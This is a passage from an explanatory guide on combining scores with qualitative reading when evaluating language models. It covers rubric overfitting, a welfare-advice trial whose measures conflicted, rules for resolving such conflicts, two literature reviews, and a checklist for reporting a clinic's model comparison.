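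These experiments trained models directly on the rubric thousands of times. Developers who adjust a prompt until a score improves optimize for it much less intensely, so the effect should be smaller, but it is in the same direction. In both cases, the evaluator can protect against the effect by keeping some test items and criteria from the developers and having someone read a sample of outputs without the rubric after each round of changes.

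### When the two kinds of evidence conflict

Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006), in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, investigated such a conflict in a British trial of welfare advice with 126 people aged 60 or over. An adviser visited them at home to check which benefits they could claim, and 60% were awarded something. Standard questionnaires on health and well-being showed almost no effect. But in interviews with 25 of the participants, those who had received money described better food, easier travel and peace of mind.

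The researchers kept both results and looked for reasons they might differ. They checked whether the interviewed group differed from the other participants, and it hardly did. They also checked whether the advice had worked as intended, and found that nearly 60% of participants already had some benefits, while 14% of those newly entitled to money had not received any by the first follow-up. They collected more data at 24 months, which supported both original results. Finally, they compared what each method had measured. The questionnaires had no items on staying independent or coping better with an existing illness, which were the changes people described in interviews. The two methods agreed on physical health, since nobody interviewed had expected money to cure them.

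Moffatt and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy was largely due to the outcome measures. Their trial was also a small pilot that could have detected only large effects, and the interviews had no comparison group. People could have been glad of the money without showing a large change on these scales.

For language models, the following rules cover most conflicts:

1. **Check that both results concern the same thing.** The model version, the messages, the users and the quality in question should all match. METR's maintainers and the automated tests disagreed partly because they applied different standards.
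2. **Recheck the evidence on both sides.** Someone should reread the items behind the score for wrong reference answers or judging errors, and a second person should code the passages behind the finding.
3. **Let the question decide which evidence counts.** One verified case proves that a failure can happen, and no average can refute it. Only a count from a suitable sample can show how often it happens, however vivid the case.
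4. **Prefer records of behaviour to people's accounts of it.** The software's log is better evidence of how many messages the receptionist opened. Her account is better evidence of why.
5. **If the conflict remains, collect new data that could settle it.** The evaluator should write down beforehand which result would favour which explanation.
6. **If nothing settles it, report both.** Averaging a good score with a bad finding produces a number that describes neither.

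### How often researchers combine them

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers from 2022 to 2024 that introduced systems for people to use with a language model. Of these, 21 were from human-computer interaction and 18 from language processing. The review classified each evaluation as quantitative or qualitative, and as intrinsic (testing the system's own capabilities) or extrinsic (testing how it performs in use). Fewer than half of the papers covered all four.

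Twenty of the 21 human-computer interaction papers tested their system in use, compared with 10 of the 18 language-processing papers. Seven language-processing papers gave qualitative results, but these were case studies or examples that the researchers selected without explaining how. Across both fields, only two papers studied a system deployed in the real world, and only five had more than 30 participants.

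Ma and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluate systems in conditions that reflect real use, with people from the groups the systems are meant for. They also recommend checking results across several methods because, for example, users' ratings may not match how well those users perform. Finally, they recommend testing whether an evaluation's measures are reliable and valid, and documenting the evaluation well enough for others to repeat it.

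*Evaluating LLMs in Experiential Context* (Dierk, Healey and Dogan, 2025) reviewed 23 papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Twenty evaluated people's experience of a system, but only four scored the model's outputs quantitatively. The reviewers searched for papers that mention automatic metrics, so the share of papers scoring outputs this way is probably even lower across the conference. The review treats evaluations of outputs, of things people made with the model, and of their experience as separate approaches, and thirteen papers combined approaches. A paper could do that with ratings alone, so the figure doesn't show how many used mixed methods.

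One of the thirteen shows why combining qualitative findings with scores can matter. In a study of CoQuest, a tool for thinking up research questions, people felt more creative using one version but rated the questions from another as more creative. Evaluators who asked only about the experience would have favoured the version whose questions were rated less creative.

Both reviews are small, and Dierk and colleagues describe theirs as work in progress. Both cover papers published before 2025 about interactive systems, where user studies are most likely. Papers that only compare models probably combine qualitative findings with scores less often.

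### What a report should disclose

SPHERE is also a template for describing an evaluation through five questions: what is being evaluated, how, by whom, over what period, and how the evaluation was validated. Two doctoral students planning to repeat a study from outside their field wrote more accurate plans once they had the study's card, which is the completed template. Two students are too few to prove much, and Ma and colleagues warn that researchers may put only the minimum into such cards.

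The template needs additions for mixed methods. *The Influence of Patient–Provider Communication on Self‐Management Among Patients With Chronic Illness*, a review of medical studies, assesses whether each mixed-methods study explained why it combined methods, joined the results, interpreted them together, dealt with contradictions, and met the standards of each method. One study met only the last of these criteria. It reported its numbers and qualitative findings separately, so readers couldn't tell whether they agreed.

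The clinic's report on A and B should therefore include at least the following:

| Item | What the clinic would report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which model to use, and why equal F1 scores did not settle it |
| Models | Exact versions, dates of the runs, settings and full prompts, and why it considered these two |
| Test messages | Where and when it collected the 1,000 messages, who labelled them, and any labels it later corrected |
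| Scores | All four counts for each model, the formula used for F1, and confidence intervals |
| Reading | Which outputs people read, how they chose them, and whether they knew which model produced them |
| Readers and participants | Their number, expertise and relation to the developers |
| Codebook | Definitions, rules for borderline cases, changes, and the date it was frozen |
| Agreement | Who coded independently, kappa and the disputed cases, or the reason for not measuring agreement |
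| Use of language models | Which coding or grading steps a model did, with what prompt, and how people checked them |
| Link between methods | Which finding led to which measure, with a joint display |
| Confirmation | Results on the original and the fresh messages, side by side |
| Conflicts | Every contradiction found, what the evaluators did about it, and what remains unexplained |
| Materials | Outputs, codebook and each coder's separate labels, or the reason for withholding them |

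The clinic can't publish its patients' messages, but it could release the codebook, the coders' labels listed by message number, and a set of invented messages that another team could use to practise applying the codes.
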